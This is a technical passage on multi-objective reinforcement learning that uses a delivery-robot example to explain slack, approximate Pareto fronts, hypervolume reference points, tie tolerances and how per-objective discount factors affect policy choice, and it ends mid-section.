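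Saisubramanian and colleagues offer a way to calculate the slack. They study agents whose first objective is their task and whose second is to avoid side effects that the designer overlooked. In one example, a robot has to push a box across a room quickly and may dirty a rug on the way. Their algorithm finds the task's lowest expected cost, then removes every action that causes a side effect and solves the task again. The difference between the two costs is the smallest slack that allows the robot to avoid all side effects. If the direct route takes 20 minutes and the best route around the rug takes 23, the slack is 3 minutes.

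This calculation effectively reverses the priorities. The robot takes the fastest route that leaves the rug clean, as it would if a clean rug came first and speed second. If the delivery company put deliveries first and collisions second, it would need a slack of at least 20 deliveries to reach the lowest possible collision figure, and with that minimum slack it would choose A. A long detour would produce an equally long slack, so Saisubramanian and colleagues let the user set the slack when the calculated value exceeds what the user would tolerate.

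The user must also set the slack when side effects are unavoidable, for example because the rug covers the whole floor. In their experiments on such cases, Saisubramanian and colleagues used 15% of the expected cost of the task, because the slacks they had calculated for avoidable side effects were typically within 15%. This figure reflects how much slack was enough in similar problems, not how much delay a user would accept to keep a floor cleaner.

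They also varied the slack between 40% and 100% of the calculated value, in a box-pushing task and in a driving task where the car could splash pedestrians. As the slack grew, the average penalty for side effects tended to fall, while the average cost of the task changed little.

Using the slack won't always be worthwhile, because the agent uses as much as it needs for even a tiny gain on the lower objective. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a case where a slack of 50% of the best expected cost avoids all side effects and a slack of 25% leaves an expected penalty of 3. Their experiments assign a penalty of 5 to one mild side effect, so the larger slack removes less than that and may not be worthwhile, but the algorithm doesn't weigh the added cost against the reduction in penalty.

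The delivery company has the same problem with a collision slack of 9. It gets C even if C makes only 0.1 more deliveries per shift than B, because deliveries have strict priority over collisions among the policies the slack allows. To prevent this, the company would have to set an exchange rate by saying how many extra deliveries justify 5 more collisions.

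## Tolerances in computing fronts and detecting ties

A slack is a loss that the company accepts on purpose, whereas its software needs tolerances because a program often can't list a whole Pareto front and can't recognise an exact tie from noisy estimates. The size of a tolerance can still remove a policy from the company's list or stop a lower objective from influencing the choice.

### Approximate dominance

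Even a short task can have a very large front. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions, and decision $i$ adds $2^{i-1}$ points to whichever of two objectives the agent chooses. There are $2^{20}$, or about a million, ways to decide. Each gives a different total on the first objective, and the two totals always add up to the same number. A policy that scores higher on one objective therefore scores lower on the other, so all of these policies are on the front.

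Programs usually settle for a shorter list that comes close to every policy. With an additive tolerance $\varepsilon_i$ on each objective, policy π′ covers policy π if

$$V_i^{\pi'} \ge V_i^{\pi} - \varepsilon_i \quad \text{for all } i.$$

With a multiplicative tolerance ε, policy π′ covers policy π if the benefits of π′ are at least those of π divided by 1 + ε and its costs are at most those of π multiplied by 1 + ε. This definition requires benefits and costs to be positive. An approximate front is a list of policies that covers every available policy.

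Suppose the company looks only at collisions and deliveries, with an additive tolerance of 5 on both. B covers A, because it has only 4 more collisions per 1,000 shifts and makes more deliveries. B also covers C, which makes only 4 more deliveries than B, but not D, which makes 10 more. The list therefore needs only B and D, which leaves out A, the safest policy. If the company counts collisions per 10,000 shifts and keeps the tolerance at 5, B has 40 more collisions than A, so the list must include A.

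| Tolerance | How the company measures results | Shortest sufficient list |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, 5 | Collisions per 1,000 shifts, deliveries | B, D |
| Additive, 5 | Collisions per 10,000 shifts, deliveries | A, B, D |
| Additive, 5 | Collisions per 1,000 shifts, deliveries beyond the first 15 | B, D |
| Multiplicative, 20% | Collisions per 1,000 or 10,000 shifts, deliveries | A, B and either C or D |
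| Multiplicative, 20% | Collisions per 1,000 shifts, deliveries beyond the first 15 | A, B, C, D |
| Multiplicative, 20% | Probability of a collision-free shift, deliveries | C alone or D alone |

Shifting the zero of a scale does not affect comparisons that use an additive tolerance, but changing the unit can, unless the company also converts the tolerance. Comparisons that use a multiplicative tolerance can change when the zero shifts but not when the unit changes. Neither change affects exact dominance, so both problems come from the approximation.

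The fourth row also shows that the shortest list may not be unique. C and D can replace each other on the list, but D has four times as many collisions. A program that returns A, B and D meets its guarantee, but the company may never learn that C exists.

Deleting policies one at a time can break the guarantee. With an additive tolerance of 5, a program could delete A because B covers it, then B because C covers it. The safest policy left is C, which has 9 more collisions than A. Each deletion was within the tolerance, but the errors added up, as they do with pairwise slack. To avoid this, the program has to check its final list against every policy it has seen.

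### How short an approximate front can be

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000), in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*, proved that a short approximate front always exists under mild conditions. The idea is to divide the range of an objective into bands whose upper end is 1 + ε times the lower end. If the largest value is R times the smallest, the number of bands is about

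$$\frac{\ln R}{\ln(1+\varepsilon)}.$$

With two objectives, the program divides the first into bands and keeps from each band the policy that does best on the second. That policy is within a factor of 1 + ε of every other policy in its band on the first objective and at least as good on the second.

The robot's deliveries range from 20 to 40, so four bands are enough for a tolerance of 20%. The company would never need more than four policies, even if its engineers proposed thousands. If the totals in the million-policy example start at 1 instead of 0, 77 policies are enough.

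Each additional objective multiplies the count by its number of bands. Energy use from 4 to 9 kWh needs five bands, so the bound for all three of the robot's objectives is 4 × 5 = 20. The list's length is polynomial in the problem size and in 1/ε, but it grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

A short list may still be hard to find. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that a program can find one efficiently exactly when it can efficiently solve a simpler problem. Given a target for each objective, it must either find a policy that meets all the targets or establish that no policy beats all of them by a factor of 1 + ε. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives* (Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger, 2006) applies this approach to discounted rewards. If policies may randomise, the simpler problem becomes a system of linear inequalities, so a program can approximate the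 front in polynomial time for a fixed number of objectives.

### Hypervolume and its reference point

A program that may keep only a few policies needs a way to compare lists of them. One list clearly beats another if, for every policy on the other list, it has one at least as good, but often neither list does. For example, the policy with the fewest collisions may be on the list with A and C, while the one with the most deliveries is on the list with B and D. Tu and colleagues point out that the decision maker then has to say what makes a list good, and they cite a survey that found over fifty scores for judging this.

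The usual score is the hypervolume. The designer picks a reference point r, a vector of poor results, and measures the volume of the region between r and the policies on the list S:

$$HV(S, r) = \text{vol}\Big(\bigcup_{\pi \in S} \{y : r \le y \le V^{\pi}\}\Big).$$

With two objectives, this is an area. If r is 41 collisions and no deliveries, policy A contributes a rectangle 40 collisions wide and 20 deliveries high, with an area of 800. C's rectangle is 31 wide and 34 high, and the part outside A's rectangle has an area of 31 × 14 = 434, so the pair scores 800 + 434 = 1,234.

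| Reference point | Best pair | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| 40 collisions, 20 deliveries | B and C | 470 |
| 41 collisions, 0 deliveries | A and C | 1,234 |
| 100 collisions, 0 deliveries | B and D | 3,450 |

A distant reference point on collisions makes the difference between 5 and 40 collisions look small, which favours D. The first row sets the reference point at the worst figure on each objective. A and D then have rectangles of zero area, because each is worst on one objective, so including them adds no area to any list.

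In *Random Pareto front surfaces*, Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2024) have the decision maker set the reference point. They report that researchers commonly put it at or near the worst values, and that some recommend going slightly beyond them. A reference point that is too demanding can exclude every policy. For example, if it is set at 5 collisions and 30 deliveries, no policy beats it on both objectives, so every list scores zero.

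Published experiments use very different reference points. Chugh (2019), in *Scalarizing Functions in Bayesian Multiobjective Optimization*, warns that a search guided by hypervolume can be sensitive to the choice of reference point. In that paper's tests, the reference point ranged from 1.5 on every objective for some problems to 900 for another.

Hypervolume rankings don't depend on units or zero points if the designer also converts the reference point, because a change of unit multiplies every area by the same number. Switching to a curved scale can change the ranking. If the company measures safety in shifts per collision, 100 collisions per 1,000 shifts becomes 10 shifts per collision, and the best pair changes from B and D to A and B.

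Researchers often rescale the objectives before computing the score. *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* takes logarithms and then sets each objective's range from the best and worst results of all the methods it compares. A method's score can therefore change when the researchers add a competitor. The paper's own method contributed 15 results to its score while others contributed 10 or 1, and adding results can raise the hypervolume but never lower it. The paper repeats the comparison with equal numbers of results and with other ranges, and its method scored highest each time.

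The choice of list can also depend on how a program searches. Checking every possible list is slow, so many programs add one policy at a time. With the reference point at 100 collisions and no deliveries, such a program starts with C and then adds D, for a score of 3,420. It misses the slightly better pair of B and D. Tu and colleagues prove that a wide family of scores, including hypervolume, has diminishing returns, meaning that a new policy adds less to a longer list. This limits how much a one-at-a-time search can lose.

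### Why noise breaks ties

Suppose an engineer finds a policy B′ that is exactly as safe as B and makes 5 more deliveries. A strict order with collisions first should prefer B′. But the company doesn't know the true collision rates, so it tests each policy on 1,000 shifts and expects about 5 collisions from each. If collisions are independent, the probability that both tests produce the same number is about

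$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \left(\frac{e^{-5}\,5^n}{n!}\right)^2 \approx 0.13.$$

In the other 87% of cases, the company chooses by collision counts and ignores deliveries. It picks B about 44% of the time.

Longer tests make exact ties even rarer. With 100,000 shifts for each policy, the counts are equal only about 1.3% of the time, although the estimated rates are much closer together.

The company therefore needs a tolerance larger than the noise but smaller than any difference it cares about. After 1,000 shifts, a tolerance of 6 collisions treats B and B′ as tied 96% of the time. It also treats A and B as tied 85% of the time, although B has five times as many collisions. After 100,000 shifts, a tolerance of 1 collision per 1,000 shifts almost always gets both comparisons right. More data allows a smaller tolerance, but a tolerance of zero fails with any amount of data.

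### Tie tolerances in learning algorithms

This problem arises at every decision a learning algorithm makes. Skalse and colleagues propose a family of algorithms that estimate the value $Q_i(s,a)$ of each action for each objective. In each state, the agent goes through the objectives in order of priority and, for each one, keeps the remaining actions whose estimates are within a tolerance τ of the best, as with slack per decision. An earlier algorithm from 1998 is the special case with τ = 0.

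Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent learns a lexicographically optimal policy if the problem is finite, the rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and its learning rates shrink suitably. The future must also be discounted, or every policy must eventually end the task. Finally, the tolerance must satisfy

$$0 < \tau < \min_{i,\,s,\,a \ne a'} |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a')|,$$

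where $q_i$ is the true value. The tolerance may change during learning, but its limit must lie in this range.

Read literally, the condition excludes exact ties, which are the cases where a priority order needs a second objective. If two actions tie exactly, the minimum difference is zero and no τ qualifies. The proof appears to need only the smallest nonzero difference, and the authors include exact ties in their discussion. But they acknowledge that even this difference is generally unknown before learning.

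With a tolerance of τ per decision, the long-run loss on each of the first two objectives is at most τ/(1 − γ), but the loss on the third has no such bound. If τ is too large, it may admit an action that is slightly worse on the first objective and as good on the second, and that action could have any value on the third.

Letting τ shrink to zero can remedy this only if τ shrinks slowly enough. Suppose two actions are equally safe and their estimates differ by $1/\sqrt{t}$ after t steps. After 10,000 steps, the difference is 0.01. A tolerance of 1/t is then 0.0001, so the agent wrongly rejects one action, and will keep doing so. A tolerance of $1/t^{1/4}$ is 0.1, so the agent keeps both. Skalse and colleagues expect a very slow decrease to work in practice, but they don't prove it.

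When the scale of the rewards is unknown, they suggest setting the tolerance as a share of the best value. Like relative slack, such a tolerance depends on where zero is set.

Their other family of algorithms adjusts the policy's parameters directly. These algorithms require each higher objective to stay within τ of the level already reached while they improve a lower one. Here τ only gives the method some slack, and it shrinks to zero faster than any of the learning rates used to update the policy. The final policy may still fall short of the optimum by an amount that depends on what the neural network can represent.

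### Methods that project gradients by priority

Some recent methods try to avoid tolerances that depend on reward scale. They use the gradient of each objective, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters improves that objective fastest.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues, in *LPPG-RL*, object that earlier algorithms require repeated tuning of thresholds to suit the rewards. Their method looks for the update d closest to the gradient of the lowest-priority objective, provided that d doesn't worsen any higher objective:

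$$\min_d \|d - g_M\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i \cdot d \ge -\varepsilon_i \text{ for all } i.$$

Every $\varepsilon_i$ is zero by default, so no tolerance has to be chosen and the set of permitted updates doesn't depend on the scale of a higher objective's reward. Multiplying that reward by 100, for example, leaves the set unchanged.

Suppose the gradient for safety is (1, 0) and the gradient for deliveries is (−1, 1). The method removes the part of the deliveries gradient that would reduce safety and moves in the direction (0, 1). Deliveries improve, while safety stays the same to a first approximation. To keep the higher objectives from stalling in this way, the method draws a number N at random before each update, with each value equally likely. It then considers only the top N objectives and aims to improve the last of them. Dividing training time equally among the objectives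 is also a choice, although it doesn't look like a parameter.

The method keeps its learning rates as well. Its convergence theorem limits the step size by

$$\alpha \le \min_i \frac{2\, g_i \cdot d}{L_i \|d\|^2},$$

where $L_i$ measures how quickly the gradient of objective i changes. Designers rarely know $L_i$. In the example, $g_1 \cdot d$ is zero, so the bound allows no step at all.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. The agent hit the obstacle under two earlier methods and under a version of the method without the random draw, but avoided it under the full method. The full method's average score for staying on the map was 98, against 100 for the other three, so a strict comparison of averages would rank it last. Qiu and colleagues count this objective as completed in all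 four cases, which amounts to a tie tolerance in the evaluation.

*Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* starts from the other end. Its update stays as close as possible to the gradient of the primary objective but must also make progress on every secondary one. The required progress is a fraction τ of the most that a step of standard length could achieve. To make τ independent of scale, the method divides each gradient by a running average of its size:

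$$\tilde g_i = \frac{g_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i + \varepsilon}},$$

where $\hat v_i$ is the average squared length of the gradient and ε is a small constant, here $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. In a test problem, multiplying the secondary objective by factors from $10^{-4}$ to $10^6$ moved its final value by only 0.0075. Under a weighted sum with fixed weights, the value ranged from 18.5 to almost zero.

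The constant ε matters when gradients become very small. If a gradient has length $10^{-4}$, then $\hat v$ is $10^{-8}$ and the scaled gradient has length 0.71. Dividing the objective by 100 lowers $\hat v$ to $10^{-12}$, so ε dominates the denominator and the scaled length drops to 0.01, although this rescaling should make no difference. In the paper's simulation, it turned the update by 66°, compared with less than 0.01° when gradients were much larger. Replacing the denominator with $\sqrt{\hat v_i(1+\varepsilon)}$ completely removes this dependence on scale.

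The fraction τ has a more lasting effect. If the two scaled gradients have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is c < 0, the primary objective improves only while

$$\tau < \frac{1 - c^2}{-c}.$$

At c = −0.8 the limit is 0.45, and a larger τ makes the primary objective worse. Setting τ to zero doesn't produce a strict priority order, because the update still isn't allowed to harm a secondary objective. If collisions were primary and deliveries secondary, the method could stop anywhere on the front where reducing collisions would also reduce deliveries, whereas a method that followed a strict order would continue to A. For τ above zero, the authors state that the method may not converge when the objectives have no common optimum. They designed it for goals such as making a neural network smaller, where a large network can often satisfy both objectives.

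### Which tolerances vanish with more computation

For a finite list of policies, an approximate front becomes exact once the tolerance is small enough. When policies are compared on collisions per 1,000 shifts and on deliveries, any additive tolerance below 4 or multiplicative tolerance below about 13% keeps A, B, C and D. The company can't calculate these limits without knowing the front, but it can keep reducing the tolerance while it has computing time. The reference point for hypervolume also stops mattering if the list may be as long as the front and the reference point is worse than every policy on the front, but it still matters if the company wants a shorter list.

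A tie tolerance can also shrink to zero, if it shrinks more slowly than the errors in the estimates. This gives the strict priority order, which may not be what the designer wanted. In the path planning of Razzaq and colleagues, for example, the second cost would have no influence. A designer who wants the second cost to count must keep a positive tolerance even with perfect estimates, and should justify its size in the same way as that of a slack.

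More computation doesn't remove the effect of τ in *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal*. In one image-classification test, τ = 0.01 produced a network about 1/9 of the original size with 94.0% accuracy, and τ = 0.05 produced one about 1/83 of the original size with 89.2% accuracy. These are different compromises between accuracy and size, so neither is closer to a correct answer.

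## Choosing a discount factor for each objective

Every value in the robot's table is a total over one shift, in which a late delivery counts as much as an early one. When a task runs for much longer, or never ends, designers usually discount later rewards, so each policy's value already depends on the discount factor γ. The Pareto front's invariance to units doesn't remove this choice, because changing units rescales early and late rewards by the same factor.

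### How the discount factor changes the front

Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 immediately and another earns 1.5 after five steps. At γ = 0.9 the delayed reward is worth $1.5 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.89$, so the first policy is better. At γ = 0.95 it is worth about 1.16, so the second is better. The order changes at about γ = 0.922. If the second policy also does better on another objective, it dominates the first when γ is above that value, and both are on the Pareto front when γ is below it.

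The same thing can happen to the robot. Suppose E makes all its deliveries two hours into the shift and the other policies make theirs after four hours. With a discount factor of γ per hour, E's 28 deliveries are worth $28\gamma^2$ and B's 30 are worth $30\gamma^4$. E's deliveries are worth more than B's if γ is below about 0.966. If the company leaves collisions and energy undiscounted, E then joins the Pareto front, although B makes more deliveries in total.

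A discount factor also has no meaning without the length of a step. A factor of 0.99 per second is about 0.55 per minute, so an engineer who changes the length of a step must convert γ as well. It may be easier to think about the delay that halves a reward's weight, which is 69 steps at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999.

### How the discount factor changes a limit

If an agent incurs a cost of c at every step forever, its discounted total is c/(1 − γ). A limit of 25 on this total allows c = 0.25 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.025 at γ = 0.999. If each step that the robot spends too close to a pedestrian costs 1, the limit allows this on a quarter of steps in the first case and on one step in 40 in the second. An engineer who raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999 to make the robot plan further ahead therefore also makes the safety limit ten times as strict.

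The company can prevent this by multiplying the total by 1 − γ, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* does in its calculations. The result is a weighted average cost per step, so a limit of 0.25 allows a constant cost of 0.25 per step whatever γ is.

But the average still gives later steps less weight. At γ = 0.99, a robot that keeps its distance for the first 138 steps can stay too close on every step after that and still meet the limit. At γ = 0.999, it has to keep its distance for 1,386 steps first. A company that cares equally about pedestrians at the start and end of a shift shouldn't use a discounted limit to protect them.

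### Why different factors don't fit into one reward

Nothing so far prevents a designer from giving each objective its own factor. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows that this causes trouble when an agent combines the objectives. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. Pitis proves that no Markov reward can combine objectives with different discount factors if the agent is to meet four conditions:

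- Expected utility: the agent's ranking of plans satisfies the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern, as does each objective's ranking.
- Dynamic consistency: today's ranking of two plans for tomorrow is the same as tomorrow's ranking of them.
- Pareto indifference: if two plans tie on every objective, the agent ranks them equally.
- Generality: the method works for any set of objectives, and each objective can affect the result.

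The first and third conditions lead to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Pareto indifference means that the agent's value for a plan depends only on the plan's values $V_1, \dots, V_k$ on the objectives. A fifty-fifty gamble between two plans has the average of their values on each objective, and the agent's own value for the gamble is also an average. The same holds for other probabilities. Only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves in this way:

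$$V_\Sigma = c + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i V_i.$$

The weights are the same in every state and for every policy. They can be negative, because Pitis wanted to allow an agent to oppose the wishes of a sociopath. A stronger condition, which requires the agent to prefer any plan that dominates another, makes all the weights positive. The theorem also assumes that all the rankings use the same probabilities.

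To see the conflict with different discount factors, take two plans that start tomorrow, and let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between their values on objective i as of tomorrow. As of today, that difference is $\gamma_i \Delta_i$. Harsanyi's theorem gives an overall difference of $\sum_i w_i \Delta_i$ tomorrow and $\sum_i w_i \gamma_i \Delta_i$ today. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to discount its own future value by a single factor $\gamma_\Sigma$, so

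$$\sum_i w_i \gamma_i \Delta_i = \gamma_\Sigma \sum_i w_i \Delta_i.$$

If the plans differ only on objective 1, this gives $\gamma_1 = \gamma_\Sigma$. If they differ only on objective 2, it gives $\gamma_2 = \gamma_\Sigma$. So $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ must be equal, and an ordinary weighted sum of the rewards then meets all the conditions.

### The agent that never starts work

Pitis illustrates the result with an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

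| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow onwards. But tomorrow the agent faces the same four plans with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table.

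A rule that ignores the past can't achieve the best value. An agent that plays with probability p at every step gets p + 3(1 − p), which is at most 3.00. To get 3.20, it has to remember that it has already played.

### Weights that depend on the past

Pitis's remedy is to let the weights change as the agent acts. The agent stores one extra number $y_i$ for each objective, starting at 1, and updates it after every step:

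$$y_i \leftarrow y_i \, \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma}.$$

The current weight of objective i is $w_i y_i$. With $\gamma_\Sigma = 1$, the weights after the first step are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing again before starting work is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while starting immediately is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts work as planned.

If the discount factors never change, a step counter is enough, because every $y_i$ depends only on the number of steps. In *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz use such a counter to turn a problem with several discount factors into an ordinary one with a single factor. Pitis also allows factors that depend on the state and action, in which case the agent needs the separate $y_i$ values.

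The remedy doesn't determine $\gamma_\Sigma$. This factor scales all the weights equally, so it doesn't affect which plan is best at a given moment, but it does affect comparisons between situations with different pasts. Pitis mentions several ways to set it, such as using the highest individual factor, and calls the choice a normative question that the paper leaves unanswered.

The changing weights can have effects the designer didn't intend. Suppose the company uses a factor of 0.99 per step for collisions and 0.999 for deliveries. After 1,000 steps, the weight of collisions relative to deliveries is about 0.01% of what it was at the start. The robot would follow its original plan consistently, but that plan involves far greater collision risks late in the task. In a finite problem, the objective with the highest factor eventually determines every choice, and the others only break ties,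 so the weighted sum turns into a priority order.

Pitis is also uneasy about letting the first step's preferences control everything that follows. One alternative is to reset the extra numbers every N steps, but the agent in the example would then play every N steps. Another, which Pitis calls historical discounting, moves the weights partway back towards the current preferences at each step. A parameter η between 0 and 1 controls how much of the past remains.

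Pitis tested historical discounting on a version of the example in which the agent gradually comes to prefer occasional play. With η = 1, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the preferences of the first step. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every ten steps, which is worth 3.105. With η = 0, it plays for five steps before settling into the same pattern, and the value drops to 2.635. The designer has to set another exchange rate here by deciding how much the first step's preferences count against later ones.

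### When the agent doesn't add its objectives

A designer who uses a Pareto front doesn't need Harsanyi's weights, and dominance itself doesn't cause inconsistency. If the rest of a plan were dominated tomorrow, replacing it would already improve the plan today, because every discount factor is positive. So an undominated plan never becomes dominated later.

The difficulty comes from choosing a compromise on the front. In the example, playing once and then working gives 0.5 for play and 2.7 for work. Tomorrow, the rest of this plan gives 0 for play and 3 for work, which is no longer a compromise. Tomorrow's front is identical to today's, so a person who applied the same rule would play again.

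With a shared factor of 0.9, the agent could get the same two values by playing with probability 0.1 at every step. The rest of this plan is the same at every step, so the agent has no reason to revise it. With the separate factors, the random plan yields only 0.1 for play, and the plan of playing once and then working dominates it.

Slack causes the same problem. Suppose work has priority, with a slack of 0.3 for the whole task. The agent can then use all the slack by playing once and working from the next step on. But if the designer's software resets the slack to 0.3 every day, the agent plays every day. To prevent this, the software has to track how much slack the agent has used.

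A strict priority order doesn't have this problem. Pitis's result doesn't apply to it because it violates continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Shakerinava and colleagues' theorem about stationary policies still holds if each priority level has its own discount factor below 1. Multiplying each objective's future value by its own positive factor doesn't change a strict order, just as changing the objective's units doesn't.

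### What preferences imply about the factor

If the designer already has complete preferences over gambles, these may determine the discount factor. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state a condition that connects the two. Let A and B be two possible futures and t an event that delays them by one step. In the first gamble, A comes after t with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise B comes immediately. In the second gamble, A and B swap places. The discount factor is the value of γ that makes the two gambles equally good:

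$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}(t \cdot A) + \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma} B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma}(t \cdot B) + \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma} A.$$

In principle, a company could find γ by asking its managers about such gambles. But the probability of the delayed future is 50.25% for γ = 0.99 and 50.03% for γ = 0.999, and hardly anyone could tell these apart. It would be easier to ask how many deliveries made one hour from now are worth one delivery made now, and then convert the answer to a factor per step.

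Bowling and colleagues' condition lets γ depend on the event. How γ varies determines whether the agent maximises a discounted total, a long-run average or the total over an episode. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show that if past events don't affect preferences about the future, each transition has a reward and a multiplier on everything after it. An undiscounted sum requires a stronger condition.

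Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to priority orders. Without a further condition, each level can have its own multiplier, which may also vary from event to event. They get one shared, constant γ only by adding an axiom like the one above, with the same γ for every event. The axiom requires any event e to shrink the difference between two futures $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ by the same factor at every level:

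$$u(e \cdot \tau_1) - u(e \cdot \tau_2) = \gamma\,\big(u(\tau_1) - u(\tau_2)\big).$$

A designer who gives collisions and deliveries the same factor is therefore making an assumption about preferences that a priority order doesn't require.

### Finding policies for several factors

Separate discount factors also make good policies more complicated. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that when rewards with different discount factors are summed, every stationary policy may fall short of the best value by more than some fixed amount, even if the problem is finite and policies can choose actions at random. In the work-and-play example, the shortfall is at least 0.2. A finite problem always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and the step number, and ignores the step number from some point on. In the example, playing once and then always working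 is such a policy.

*Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* adds constraints. If any policy meets them, there is an optimal policy that may randomise at first but follows a fixed, non-random rule from some step onwards. Randomisation adds no more actions in total than there are constraints. The paper also shows that policies of this kind are optimal for problems with several criteria, and gives a linear program for finding approximate solutions.

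Requiring a stationary policy makes the constrained problem much harder. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, by Feinberg, proves that finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard when a constrained problem has several discount factors. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a version with m states and 2m − 1 constraints, each with a different discount factor, in which even deciding whether a solution exists is NP-hard.

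The proof uses the same round-trip problem as the result for deterministic policies. With one discount factor, a stationary policy that randomises may reach the required total by mixing short and long trips. Requiring the correct total for enough different factors rules out such mixtures, so only a true round trip meets the requirement. According to the abstract of Feinberg's paper, the hardness results apply only to stationary and deterministic policies, so they don't conflict with the linear program for policies that change over time.

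Some special cases are manageable. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives a practical algorithm for minimising one discounted cost subject to a limit on another with a different factor. *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs* considers only stationary, deterministic policies and finds them by mixed integer programming, which handles yes-or-no choices. The search can take very long in the worst case, and it may miss better policies that change over time.

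Temporal logic goals can require even more memory. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) studies formulas that give more credit the sooner an agent satisfies them. With one shared discount factor, there is an optimal policy that needs only finite memory, although it may need more as the factor rises. An optimal policy may need infinite memory when there are several factors, because it must balance quantities that shrink at different rates.

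### One shared factor

*A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2019) reports that most research on several objectives uses the same discount factor for all of them. It cites a proof that stationary policies with randomisation are then enough to reach every point on the Pareto front. A shared factor also avoids Pitis's impossibility result.

These reasons show that a shared discount factor is convenient, but not that the objectives should have the same one. Pitis points out that earlier work on combining tasks assumed equal factors without justifying the assumption. The designer also has to choose the shared value. If the company sets it high enough for the robot to plan a long route, the same value determines how much a collision far in the future counts.

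### Separate factors

Feinberg and Shwartz argue that separate factors arise naturally when costs decline for unrelated reasons. For example, interest rates determine the present value of money, while technical progress lowers the price of computer components. The designer can then calculate the factors. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the factor for money is 1/1.05, or about 0.95. If the price of electricity also falls by 10% a year, the factor for energy use is 0.9/1.05, or about 0.86.

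*Intelligent Autonomous Intersection Management* (Gunarathna, Karunasekara and colleagues, 2022) argues for separate factors for a different reason. Its simulated cars have to keep a safe distance from the car in front and reach an intersection at a scheduled time. Keeping a distance is a short-term task because the car in front can change speed at any moment, while success in arriving on time becomes clear only at the end. Gunarathna and colleagues argue that an agent with one fixed factor learns only one of the two tasks. Their method learns both with a single estimate of each action's value, while preserving the different time scales.

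This argument is about learning, since a crash in ten seconds is as serious as a crash in one. A designer can use a low discount factor to help an agent learn to avoid crashes and still judge the finished policy by its undiscounted crash rate. Otherwise, a discount factor chosen to speed up training also determines how much weight safety gets.

A designer who uses separate discount factors must choose one for each objective. If the agent combines the objectives, the designer must also decide whether the agent should stick to its first plan or revise it later.

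### No discounting

For safety, no discounting (as in the Safety First model) is often the easiest choice to defend, because an injury next month is as bad as the same injury today. But if a robot runs forever with a constant risk of collision, its expected number of collisions is infinite under every policy, so the company would have to compare long-run averages instead. These averages ignore anything that happens only for a limited time. A policy with a thousand collisions in its first year and none afterwards has the same average as a policy with no collisions.

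Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, studies criteria that can rank policies with the same long-run average. Suppose one policy alternates between 20 deliveries a day and none, starting with 20 today, while another makes 14 today and 10 every day after that. Both average 10 a day. The first is ahead by 6 after odd-numbered days and behind by 4 after even-numbered days. The overtaking criterion prefers a policy whose running total eventually stays ahead, so it can't rank these two. Average overtaking uses the average of the daily leads, which is 1, and prefers the first policy. The first policy's lead in discounted total also approaches 1 as γ approaches 1. Jonsson identifies conditions on preferences that lead to these last two criteria.

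Policies for long-run averages can be complicated when there are several objectives. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) proves that an agent may need both memory and randomisation even to come close to a point on the front, although finite memory is enough. If the goal is instead a high probability that every average stays above its target, the agent may need infinite memory.

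Feinberg and Shwartz warn that if a designer discounts some objectives and averages others, the sum may have no optimal policy. Suppose the agent discounts play at 0.5 as before but judges work by its long-run average. If it plays for n steps and then works forever, it scores $1 - 0.5^n$ for play plus 0.3 for work. Each extra step of play brings the total closer to 1.3, but playing forever scores only 1. When the states and actions are finite, a sum of discounted rewards always has an optimal policy, even if the discount factors differ.

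The delivery company can simply add up its results because each shift ends, but it still has to decide how long a period to count. If the robot drains its battery to make a few extra deliveries, a total for one shift doesn't include the wear on the battery, while a total for a year would include the cost of replacing it.

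## Picking one policy from the Pareto front

The robot has to start each shift with one policy, not a whole Pareto front. Even a random mixture of B and C is a single policy with its own value vector. The final choice comes from a selection rule, which may be a formula or a person's judgment. The examples in this section use only collisions and deliveries, so the candidates are A, B, C and D.

### Weights applied afterwards

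The simplest rule computes the front first and applies a weighted sum to the result:

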